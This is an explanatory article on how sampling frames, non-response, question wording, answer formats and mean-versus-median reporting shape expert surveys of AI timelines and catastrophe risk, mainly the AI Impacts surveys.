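# How sampling and question wording distort survey estimates of AI timelines and catastrophe

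## What do these surveys ask, and why do their headline numbers differ so much?

For more than fifteen years, researchers have surveyed AI specialists, forecasters and the general public about the future of artificial intelligence. They mostly ask when machines will match people at most or all kinds of work (an "AI timeline") and how likely advanced AI is to lead to a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Newspapers and policy reports tend to report the results as single figures, which differ by decades on the date and by a factor of ten or more on the risk.

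The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), also called the AI Impacts survey after the research project behind it. AI Impacts sent it to researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts has published the 2024 results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review for the think tank RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), still treated the 2023 round as the latest large expert survey.

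*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a combined forecast that gives a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) by 2047 and of "full automation of labour" (FAOL) by 2116, although the two sound like nearly the same event. The median respondent put the risk of human extinction, or something comparably bad, at 5%. In February 2026, people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk (risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) gave 2033 as the date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 25%. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) found that only about 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry.

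| Who answered | When | Replies | What the question asked for | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues: authors at six leading AI venues | October 2023 | 1,714 | When "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" (HLMI) | 50% by 2047 |
| Same survey | October 2023 | 774 | When machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people (FAOL) | 50% by 2116 |
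| Same survey | October 2023 | 1,321 | Probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline | Median 5% |
| AI safety and existential-risk leaders at a summit | February 2026 | 59 who agreed to publication | Year with a 50% chance of AGI, meaning AI able to automate fully more than 90% of the job roles in the 2025 economy | Median 2033 |
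| Same summit | February 2026 | 59 | Probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with no cause named | Median 25% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues: authors of AI papers on a preprint archive | June–July 2024 | 3,718 | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% existential risk |

No two rows contain the same question. The summit's definition of AGI requires AI to cover nine jobs in ten, while HLMI requires every task. The summit's question about extinction has a deadline and does not mention AI, so a respondent could count nuclear war. A researcher could also consistently put 5% on extinction and name misinformation as the chief worry. Some of the spread in the last column is therefore not disagreement. How much depends on how each survey turned a group's opinions into a headline number.

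### From a population to a headline

A survey starts with a population, the people whose views the number is supposed to describe. Nobody has a register of AI researchers. After looking for one, O'Donovan and colleagues built their own list from 43,325 articles with 165,226 authors, including social scientists who study AI and scientists in other fields who merely use it. AI Impacts collected about 21,800 names from one year's papers at six venues. The list from which surveyors draw the people they invite is called the sampling frame. Anyone missing from the frame can't be invited, so a frame of conference authors leaves out the engineer who trains models at a company and never publishes.

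The choice of whom to survey can change the result even when the question stays the same. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), three groups estimated when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert answered 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, answered 2028.

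Surveys also differ in how they recruit respondents. AI Impacts wrote to each author individually, offered $50, and described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views about extinction would have no special reason to take part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports a survey of people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject, using nearly the same extinction question as AI Impacts. Their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% for the AI researchers. Self-selection is the obvious explanation for the gap, but the organisers also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, offered bands instead of letting people give any number, and asked more than two years later.

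Most people invited to take these surveys do not reply. In the AI Impacts survey, 2,778 people replied out of 18,459 with working email addresses, or 15% (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024 preprint). If the people who replied hold different views from those who did not, the results suffer from non-response bias. A commenter under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suggested that researchers unconcerned about AI risk may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, thinks the effect is small. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods (2025), she points out that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought, and so had little reason to seek the survey out, also had a median of 5%.

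Those who do reply are subject to the framing effect, in which people's answers change with the way a question is posed, even when its subject stays the same or nearly the same. AI Impacts tested for this in its survey by giving half the respondents fixed probabilities and asking for the years ("how many years until a 50% chance of HLMI?"), and giving the other half fixed years and asking for the probabilities. The estimated time until a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years in one half and 34 in the other. The gap between the HLMI and FAOL estimates may also be a framing effect, though Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes it.

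Framing in this narrow sense is easy to confuse with asking about something else. Questions about what worries experts don't measure how likely they think those outcomes are. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, shows how far two sensible-looking rankings can differ. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth among the experts' top concerns but twentieth by severity. (All the experts chose top concerns, but each rated severity only for risks within their own expertise, which may explain part of the difference.) Questions about policy preferences don't measure probability either. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half the researchers in a survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Someone might hold that view whether they put the risk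 of extinction at 2% or 50%.

The answer format also affects estimates. A survey may offer an empty box, a set of bands, or a line reading "1 in ___". Any numbers already on the page can cause anchoring, which means that respondents' answers shift toward a number or scale they have just seen. AI Impacts discusses a case in which people first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were almost a million times lower. The examples and the format changed together, so anchoring may account for only part of the difference.

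The headline number also depends on whether the answers are summarized by their mean or their median. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are, and the median is the middle answer when they are put in order. If five people say 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62%, the median is 5% but the mean is 16%, because the one high answer raises the mean without changing the median. The real answers to the extinction question in the table show a similar gap, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Both figures are valid, but the median describes the typical respondent while the mean is the average of everyone's probability, so reporting only one gives readers a very different impression from reporting only the other.

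Calculating a date takes more steps. Grace and colleagues collected three points from each respondent, each pairing a year with a probability, and fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to show how that person's probability rises over time. They then averaged all the respondents' curves and found the year when the average reached 50%, which was 2047. This is not the date that the middle respondent gave, and another way of fitting or averaging the curves could have produced a different year from the same replies.

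Finally, most people read about these surveys in a journalist's or analyst's summary, which may misstate the question or the result. Gizmodo's headline, *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, omitted "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the article described the 5% as the chance that AI becomes uncontrollable and wipes out humanity. AI Impacts had a separate question about loss of control, with a median of 10%. The news site IFLScience mistakenly called the 5% median the mean. Specialists make mistakes too. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, but the question included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Some respondents may have misread it in the same way, which Grace and colleagues suggest as one possible reason for the late date.

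### Why a bigger survey is not automatically a better one

Two kinds of error affect these surveys. Random error comes from who happens to be in the sample. If twenty researchers answer a question today and another twenty answer it tomorrow, the averages will differ even though nobody has changed their mind. Bias shifts the results in the same direction every time, like a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy.

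More replies shrink random error, and by a known amount. The usual measure for a mean is the standard error,

standard error = s / √n,

where n is the number of replies and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the individual answers scatter. In 2022 only 149 people answered the extinction question, with a standard deviation of 22.1 percentage points, so the standard error was 22.1/√149, or about 1.8 points. In 2023 there were 1,321 answers and a standard deviation of 23 points, which brings the standard error down to about 0.6. Nine times the replies bought a threefold gain in precision.

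The researchers' answers were scattered about as widely as before. Grace and colleagues likewise write that the narrower band around the 2023 timeline forecast reflects a larger sample, "not respondents' predictions converging". A narrow band means that the surveyors have estimated the average answer precisely, but that average can still be a poor guide to the future.

Bias does not contain n at all. For non-response, the error in the mean is

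bias = (1 − r) × (mean of those who replied − mean of those who did not),

where r is the share who replied. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the researchers who ignored the 2023 invitation would have averaged 10% on the extinction question, where those who replied averaged 16.2%. With r at 0.15, the bias is 0.85 × 6.2, or about 5.3 points, and the true average for everyone invited is 10.9%. Now invite ten times as many people and let the same 15% reply. The standard error falls to 0.2 points. The bias is still 5.3 points, and the survey now reports the wrong number with great confidence.

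A larger sample doesn't remove the effect of wording either. A question that pushes estimates upwards will do so whether twenty people answer or twenty thousand. But a large sample does make it possible to measure the effect, because it can be split into groups that are still large. AI Impacts assigns its alternative wordings at random, so when two groups' answers differ by more than random error would explain, the wording is the likely cause. This method doesn't work for non-response, because researchers can't randomly assign people to reply.

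### Forecasts that nobody can score in time

Most forecasts can be checked by waiting. If a meteorologist gives a 5% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about five of them. Forecasters call this match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies calibration. Extinction forecasts can't be checked this way because extinction can happen only once. If it happens, nobody will be left to check the forecasts, and if it hasn't happened by 2100, that won't show whether 5% or 0.05% was the better estimate. The question in the table also has no deadline. Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive are easier to check, but most can be checked only after the decisions they are supposed to inform. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

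So surveyors have to test the quality of these estimates indirectly. One test is whether answers stay the same when only the wording changes, and Grace and colleagues count the framing effects in their own survey as evidence against the accuracy of their respondents' forecasts. Another is whether the answers are consistent with each other. The loss-of-control question covers only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, yet its median answer was twice that of the question covering all the ways. A person with consistent beliefs could not hold both estimates. Surveyors can also compare people who replied with those who did not, and check how accurately respondents predicted nearer events, such as when AI would master particular tasks, though skill at those predictions may not carry over to extinction.

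Agreement among estimates is much weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts extinction question. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than human experts'. But language models learn from much of the same text, so their agreement could come from a shared error as easily as from a shared insight.

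O'Donovan and colleagues would rather surveys did not ask for probabilities at all. They argue that asking researchers to forecast treats them as having privileged access to the future and hides how varied and unsure their opinions are. Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that policy already rests on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone writes them down, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. She claims little more for the figures and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

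## How far does the wording move the expected arrival of human-level AI?

AI Impacts uses a split-sample design, which randomly assigns respondents to different versions of a question, so it can measure the effect of its wording. Comparing two separate surveys can't isolate that effect, because they usually differ in respondents and year as well as in the question asked.

The design can also show that a change of wording made no difference. In 2023 AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave half the respondents an extra example of such research, on detecting bias in AI models. The two groups answered so similarly (p = 0.56, with 1,329 replies) that Grace and colleagues merged them. So AI researchers don't change their answers with every change of wording, though their timeline estimates do change a great deal.

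### Every task, or every occupation

AI Impacts has two versions of its main timeline question. About two-thirds of respondents get the HLMI version, about machines that can do "every task", and the rest get the FAOL version, about "all occupations". In the questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the HLMI question has little introduction. Respondents read the definition, with an instruction to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself (such as jury service) and the words "Think feasibility, not adoption". They are also told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" before they give their forecast.

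Respondents in the FAOL group forecast the automation of particular occupations before they reach the question about full automation of labour. They read that an occupation is fully automatable once machines can do it without help, better and at lower cost than people. They then forecast when this will be true of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and of a job they name themselves as likely to be among the last to become automatable. AI Impacts labelled this part of the questionnaire "HLMI via jobs", so its designers evidently meant it as another way of asking for the same date.

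They did not get the same date, as the combined forecasts that Grace and colleagues report for three rounds show.

| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 10% chance | FAOL, 50% chance | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |

(Older accounts give 2059 for HLMI in 2022. AI Impacts later improved its data cleaning, which moved the figure by a year.)

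The gap is also in the wrong direction. If an occupation is made up of tasks, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Yet in 2023 the FAOL group expected to wait 93 years for a 50% chance, 3.9 times as long as the 24 years the HLMI group expected. For a 10% chance, the waits were 14 years and 4 years, a ratio of 3.5. The occupations version seems to lengthen the whole forecast by a similar factor.

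### Why do occupations get the later date?

The two versions differ in several ways, so the experiment measures only the combined effect of those differences. But other answers in the same surveys make some explanations for that effect much less likely than others.

Only the HLMI group had to assume that research continues undisturbed, so the FAOL group could allow for a war or a collapse. That would push their dates back, but not nearly far enough to explain the gap between the two groups. In 2023 the HLMI group's forecast was 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, and a straight line between those points gives about 30% by 2037. The FAOL group's forecast for 2037 was 10%. Disruption alone would lower 30% to 10% only if respondents saw a two-in-three chance of a disaster that halts AI research within fourteen years, and it is hard to believe that many did.

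In the preprint of their 2023 results, Grace and colleagues suggested two further explanations, based on testing the questions beforehand, which they left out of the journal version. One was that people mistook feasibility for adoption, which is understandable because "automation" in ordinary speech means that machines have actually replaced someone. But the FAOL group read the instruction about feasibility twice, including a reminder next to the question about the last occupation. The dates for particular jobs don't fit this explanation well either. Adoption should be slow in surgery, where licensing, liability and public trust are obstacles, and fast among AI researchers, who build the technology and could start using it immediately. Respondents to the 2016 survey expected the reverse. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives median waits of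 31 to 46 years for surgeons and 80 to 124 years for AI researchers, depending on where respondents had taken their first degree.

The preprint also suggests that people include physical work when they think about occupations but forget it when they think about tasks. The AI researcher doesn't fit this explanation either, because the job is done at a desk. Truck driving, which requires controlling a heavy vehicle in traffic, got the earliest dates of the four jobs, 10 to 13 years. When the FAOL group in 2023 wrote in the occupation they expected to be automated last, the largest category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare with 56, management with 49, and arts, entertainment, sport and media with 39. If respondents had mainly doubted robots' physical skills, they would have named manual jobs such as plumbing. The HLMI group may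 still have forgotten physical work, which would make its date too early, but correcting for that would not close the gap, because a desk job is enough to produce it.

The remaining explanations concern jobs themselves. A sensible forecast of FAOL depends on when the occupation that is hardest to automate will be automated, and the questionnaire makes respondents think of that occupation immediately beforehand. Their final answers seem to follow the job they named. Among people who gave years for fixed probabilities, the average wait for the last occupation fell by about 32 years between 2022 and 2023, and the wait for FAOL by about 38, while the wait for HLMI fell by only 12 (all after removing the most extreme answers). The margins are wide, at 5 to 59 years for the last occupation, so this evidence is only suggestive. People answering the HLMI question should have considered the hardest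 task to automate in the same way, but the questionnaire didn't prompt them to.

Naming the last job can't be the full explanation, though, because respondents had already given a very late date for AI researchers before they were asked to name it. In 2016, those with first degrees from Asia expected machines to manage every task in 30 years but the job of AI researcher in 109, while those with first degrees from North America expected 74 and 124. Different people answered the two questions, and fewer than a hundred answered the one about FAOL, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Still, the forecasts are inconsistent, because a machine that can do every task can also do an AI researcher's job.

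Respondents to the 2023 survey expected that in 19 years, five years before HLMI, AI would be able to take a one-sentence research question, run the machine-learning study and write a paper fit for a leading conference. They expected the occupation of AI researcher to become automatable only after HLMI. Much the same work therefore got an earlier date when the survey described it as a task than when it described it as a job. Some of the difference arises because writing one acceptable paper is easier than doing everything human researchers do, better and more cheaply. But respondents who do this job for a living may also think it includes more than the tasks they could list, such as choosing the question or sensing that a result is wrong. If so, they think of "all occupations" as covering more than "every task", and the two events differ for them, whatever the definitions imply.

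Nobody has run the experiment that would show what causes the gap between the FAOL and HLMI forecasts. AI Impacts would have to ask some people about FAOL without the list of jobs, ask others about HLMI after the list, and give everyone the same sentence about disruption. Instead it has repeatedly compared the same two versions of the question, which establishes that the gap exists but doesn't show why. It has also invited respondents to both versions to comment on how they interpreted the question. Those comments might show how many people were thinking of adoption or robots, but Grace and colleagues do not use them to explain the gap.

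We also can't tell from the gap which date is nearer the truth. AI Impacts has a third method, in which researchers estimate how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area has covered since they entered it, and the surveyors project that pace forward. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This is only weak support for the HLMI date, because an area such as speech recognition can reach human level long before machines can do everything. Grace and colleagues also admit that no particular share of areas reaching human level would amount to human-level AI.

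### Naming a year or naming a probability

Comparing fixed-years with fixed-probabilities questions is a much cleaner experiment, because the event and its definition stay the same. Some respondents estimate when the chance that the event has happened will reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while others estimate the chance that it will happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person keeps the same format throughout the survey.

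The two formats collect different points on one probability curve, so a consistent person would produce the same curve in either format. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance within 17 years must give more than 50% for 20 years. In 2023, the combined forecast of the 875 people who answered with years reached 50% at 17 years. The 837 who answered with probabilities were asked directly about 20 years, but their combined forecast did not reach 50% until year 34.

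Fixed-years questions also gave the later dates in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues saw an effect of the format in every prediction question of the 2016 survey, and in the pilot studies before it. A separate team, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), found the effect again in *Forecasting AI Progress*, a late-2019 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 2,652 people contacted, 524 replied and 289 gave usable forecasts for human-level AI. Zhang and colleagues split their sample between the two formats and checked which characteristics of a respondent or a questionnaire went with a shorter timeline. The format had the largest clear effect in a statistical model that included all of these characteristics.

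Zhang and colleagues overstate the size of this effect, however. They write that fixed-probabilities questions made timelines 57% shorter, but the figure in their model is −0.570 on a logarithmic scale. Since e^−0.570 is about 0.57, those timelines were 57% as long, or 43% shorter. The standard error of 0.195 gives a plausible range of roughly 17% to 61% shorter. The 2023 AI Impacts result, 17 years against 34, is 50% shorter, well within that range.

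Zhang and colleagues ask anyone who cites this result to add a warning. They tested many possible influences at once, which raises the odds that one looks important by chance, and none of their findings would survive the standard correction for this (Holm's method). The warning would be serious for a one-off finding, but it matters less here because the 2016 survey had already found the same effect in the same direction and two later rounds found it again.

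The question format can affect whether people appear to have changed their minds. Zhang and colleagues resurveyed respondents from the 2016 survey, using the old wording and format, and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers about HLMI. The group's forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, which was not a statistically significant change. When they analysed the formats separately, people answering fixed-years questions showed a significant change (p = 0.03), but those answering fixed-probabilities questions did not (p = 0.86). Each half had too few people to support a firm conclusion, but a survey that had used only one format would have reported that format's result as its finding.

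Which format should a reader believe? Neither team can say. Checking would require events that have already happened, and HLMI has not. Forecasting researchers had documented the difference before 2016, but Grace and colleagues found "no clear guidance" in that literature on which format is more accurate, and Zhang and colleagues list the question, along with the cause of the effect, as work for the future. (Forecasts of nearer milestones offer a partial check, which belongs with the rest of the record on accuracy.)

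AI Impacts gives the two formats equal weight because it has no reason to prefer one. This is reasonable, but the headline date depends on it. The 2023 survey's combined forecast was 24 years, or 2047. Using only fixed-probabilities questions would have given 2040, and using only fixed-years questions would have given 2057. Some surveys before 2016 asked only for years at fixed probabilities, so their dates probably lean early for this reason alone.

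### What counts as human-level

The wordings compared so far were at least meant to describe the same event, but surveys also set different thresholds for human-level AI, often under the same name. A 2012–13 survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the abbreviation HLMI. AI Impacts based its definition on theirs but made it stricter. Zhang and colleagues then used "HLMI" for both the AI Impacts definition and a looser one of their own.

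| Survey | What machines must be able to do | How much of it | How well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Human professions | "Most" | At least as well as a typical human |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | Tasks | Every one | Better and more cheaply than human workers |
| AI Impacts, FAOL | Occupations | All | Better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019, main sample | Economically relevant tasks | More than 90% | Better than the median person paid to do them |
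| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Job roles in the 2025 economy | More than 90% | Well enough to automate the role fully |

A machine could pass Müller and Bostrom's test while performing badly in a large minority of professions, being average in the rest, and costing more than the people it matched. Such a machine would fall far short of HLMI as AI Impacts defines it. The shared abbreviation makes the two easy to confuse, and the 2026 review by Sarma and colleagues mistakenly attaches the older, weaker wording to HLMI. A reader who relies on the review will take 2047 as the date when machines match an ordinary person in most professions. AI Impacts actually asked about machines that beat human workers at everything, on both price and quality, and a consistent respondent would expect the weaker milestone sooner.

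Two definitions that use the same percentage can also describe very different levels of automation. Imagine an economy of 100 jobs, each made up of 10 tasks, in which machines can do 900 of the 1,000 tasks. If the other 100 tasks make up 10 whole jobs, machines can fully automate the remaining 90 jobs, but if every job includes one of those tasks, they can't fully automate any. Machines could therefore do more than 90% of *tasks*, the threshold Zhang and colleagues asked about, long before they could do more than 90% of *roles*, the threshold in the safety leaders' question. Far more than a tenth of today's roles involve physical work, so software alone can't meet the safety leaders' definition. Some of them said that physical work had pushed their dates later. Their median of 2033 might have been even earlier if the question had covered only work done at a computer.

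A looser definition of human-level AI gave a slightly later date than a strict one in surveys three years apart. The strict definition, used in 2016, gave 2058 when Zhang and colleagues recalculated that forecast by their own method. Their looser definition, put to a new sample from the same two conferences in 2019, gave 2060. Grace and colleagues had predicted that looser definitions would give earlier dates in the surveys before theirs, all else being equal, which it rarely is. Perhaps the looser definition did make forecasts earlier while growing caution among researchers made them later, or perhaps respondents had a general picture of human-level AI in mind and paid little attention to the exact wording. Nobody assigned the two definitions at random, so the results can't show which explanation is right.

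The milestones in the same survey show how misleading such comparisons can be. In 2016 AI Impacts asked when each would be *feasible*, meaning that a leading lab could do it within a year if it tried. Zhang and colleagues asked when someone would have achieved it and made it public, which can only happen later. Yet 13 of the 18 milestones they repeated got earlier dates in 2019. The date for an AI-written novel on the *New York Times* bestseller list moved almost 25 years earlier. Researchers' opinions had changed enough to hide the effect of the stricter wording. Similarly, the 14 years between the safety leaders' 2033 and the AI researchers' 2047 can't be attributed to the definition, because the two groups are very different and answered more than two years apart.

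### Is the 13-year shift real?

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the expected date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. This 13-year shift may not be meaningful, since changing the question format moves the date by 17 years and asking about occupations instead of tasks moves it by 69.

Wording doesn't explain the fall in the expected wait between 2022 and 2023, because AI Impacts used the same definition and the same two question formats in both years. A bias present in both surveys can distort the dates without creating a difference between them. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Grace and colleagues tested the shift among people who answered fixed-probabilities questions, using a method that sets aside the most extreme answers, and found that the expected wait had fallen by 12.5 years, with a 95% interval from 7.6 to 17.4. A little over one of those years is the time that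 had passed between the surveys. They report no such test for the fixed-years half, but its expected wait of 34 years in 2023 was still shorter than the 37 years that both formats together had given in 2022.

In 2022 AI Impacts wrote only to authors from two conferences, and in 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. Newcomers who expected faster progress could have shifted the estimated HLMI date without anybody changing their mind. But in 2023 the dates given by respondents from the original two conferences differed from everyone else's by only about a quarter of a year.

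The occupations version moved in the same direction, from 2164 to 2116. This drop of 48 years is larger than the 13-year drop for HLMI because the starting date was further away. The wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24 and the wait for FAOL from 142 to 93, a cut of about 35% in each case. That two groups who disagree about the date by most of a century shortened their forecasts by the same proportion is good evidence that AI researchers' expectations had changed, and that the shift was not a quirk of one question.

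The earlier rounds are less reassuring, because between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date moved one year closer while the FAOL date moved 26 years further away. Anyone following only one version of the question would have missed this conflict. Forecasts for nearer goals also hardly changed in 2023: across the 32 tasks that AI Impacts repeated from 2022, the average date moved one year earlier, and for 11 tasks the date moved later. Researchers had revised their view of the distant future far more than their view of the next decade. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and the answers can't show whether respondents had learned something from it about the long run or whether only the mood had changed.

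None of this makes the 2047 date more reliable. A steady bias cancels out when AI Impacts compares one of its rounds with another, but it stays in the date and fully affects any comparison with a survey that asked differently. If a survey with only fixed-probabilities questions had reached the same researchers in October 2023, it would have put HLMI seven years earlier than AI Impacts did, even though the researchers' opinions were the same.

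## How does the wording change the estimated risk of catastrophe?

Newspapers mostly reported one risk figure from the AI Impacts survey, a median 5% chance of human extinction or something comparably bad. In 2023 AI Impacts asked about outcomes of this kind in four ways, and three of them gave a median of 5%. The median seems to change little with the wording compared with estimated arrival dates, which move by decades. Other ways of summarising the same answers vary much more than the median does.

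Every respondent got a general question about the long-run effect of HLMI. They had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". At the end of the survey, each respondent also got one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and answered it with a probability. The table shows the results Grace and colleagues report, with a short label for each question.

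| Question | What respondents put a probability on | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Gave at least 10%, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | An "extremely bad" long-run impact, assuming HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 5% | 38% |
| All causes | "Future AI advances" causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control | "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it | 661 | 10% | 10% | 51% |
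| 100 years | "Future AI advances" causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | Not asked | 5% | 41% |

(Grace and colleagues sometimes write "greater than 10%" for the last column, but only "at least 10%" fits their medians.)

Adding a deadline lowered the estimates, as it should. The share of people giving at least 10% fell from 47% to 41%, and the mean fell from 16.2% to 14.4% (the latter figure appears in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025). Taken at face value, the means imply that researchers expect almost nine-tenths of the danger to fall within a century. That is reasonable for someone who expects HLMI by 2047, but a little odd for someone who shares the FAOL forecast, which gives only an even chance that machines will be able to do every job by 2116. Those people may think the danger comes earlier, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

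The general question drew the lowest answers of the four, with a mean of 9%, although it should have drawn the highest. Extinction is only one example of the extremely bad outcomes it covers, and respondents could take the arrival of HLMI for granted. The most likely reason for the low answers is the format. Respondents had to divide 100 points among five outcomes, so giving more to the worst one meant taking points away from good futures. The other questions asked for a single number, which respondents could give without considering how likely the alternatives were.

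Grace and colleagues call the answers "mostly consistent" and suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes people imagined were extinction or disempowerment. If so, extinction or disempowerment should be slightly less likely than an extremely bad outcome in general, but its mean estimate was nearly twice as high. Everybody answered the general question and one of the others, so the individual replies could be used to count how many people gave inconsistent estimates.

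The median answer to the general question hid a fall in researchers' estimates between 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, but the median was 5% in both years, as it had been in 2016. Wording does not explain the fall, because the questions were nearly identical, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

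### When the part outweighs the whole

The loss-of-control question leaves out some of the dangers that the all-causes question covers, such as terrorists designing a virus with an AI model that follows their instructions. Yet its median was twice the all-causes median in both 2022 and 2023.

The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% makes the difference between the two sets of answers look larger than it is. Of every hundred people who got the all-causes question in 2023, 53 answered below 10% and 47 answered 10% or more, so the median was 5%. If four of the 53 had answered 10% or more instead, the median would have jumped to 10%, because hardly anyone picks a number between 5% and 10%. The gap between the two medians therefore reflects the answers of about four people in a hundred, and with samples of this size, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The 2022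 medians are even less reliable because they came from only 149 and 162 people.

But this doesn't make the answers coherent, because the estimate for loss of control alone should have been clearly lower than the estimate for the overall risk. Equal estimates would make sense only if researchers thought loss of control was practically the only danger, and they don't. In the same survey, 73% said that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserves substantial or extreme concern.

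Each person saw only one of the questions, so the inconsistency is between groups, not within any one person's answers. AI Impacts formed the groups at random, so they should have held much the same beliefs. One explanation is the conjunction fallacy: people often judge a specific story more likely than the broader category that contains it. "Human inability to control" AI gives the reader a specific story, while "future AI advances" does not. Another possibility is that some people misread the question. Asked for the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing human extinction", a hurried reader may take the inability as given and estimate only the chance that it would lead to extinction, which should be higher. AI Impacts asked test respondents to think aloud as they took the survey, which is a good way to catch such misreadings, but it's impossible to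 tell from the medians whether any remained. The 2024 round of the survey is the obvious place to check whether the reversal is more than a fluke.

The reversal limits what the headline estimate can support. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace argues that the different versions of the question support one another. If some researchers put the risk within 100 years at 5% or more, and others say the same about one specific cause, then the whole group must put the total risk, from all causes and for all time, at 5% or more. This follows if people's beliefs are coherent. But the same reasoning applied to the loss-of-control question implies that researchers put the total risk at 10% or more, and the median was 5% when AI Impacts asked for the total directly. Grace's conclusion still holds because she relies on the lowest of the medians, but the same argument can't justify a higher estimate.

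### Extinction, or something like it

All three questions at the end of the survey combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Grace explains that AI Impacts wanted to cover every scenario that would effectively be the end of humanity, including those with survivors. As a result, readers can't separate the probability of extinction from that of disempowerment. A researcher who says 5% might mean 4% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment, or nearly all of it for disempowerment.

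Grace concedes that literal extinction may well account for a low share of the estimate. Some respondents wrote in other risks when given the chance, and in her experience AI researchers often express more concern about things other than extinction. She adds that "extinction" and "disempowerment" may bring different causes to mind, so shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead. *The AI Risk Spectrum* shortens it this way, giving the 14.4% as "extinction risk within 100 years" with no mention of disempowerment.

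"Disempowerment" is also vaguer than "extinction". Elsewhere in the survey, AI Impacts' list of possible concerns included automation that leaves most people economically powerless and AI systems with the wrong goals that reduce the role of humans in making decisions. Some researchers would call either one severe and permanent disempowerment, while others would consider it bad but temporary. Grace says the distinction between extinction and outcomes about as bad is unimportant for many purposes. That's true when deciding whether the subject deserves serious attention, but a government choosing between biosecurity and competition policy needs separate estimates for extinction and disempowerment.

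Surveyors can avoid the vagueness by asking about a measurable event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* sets the threshold at the death of 10% of the global population. This changes what the survey measures, because a disaster that killed 10% of people would leave most alive, and a loss of human control that killed no one would not count.

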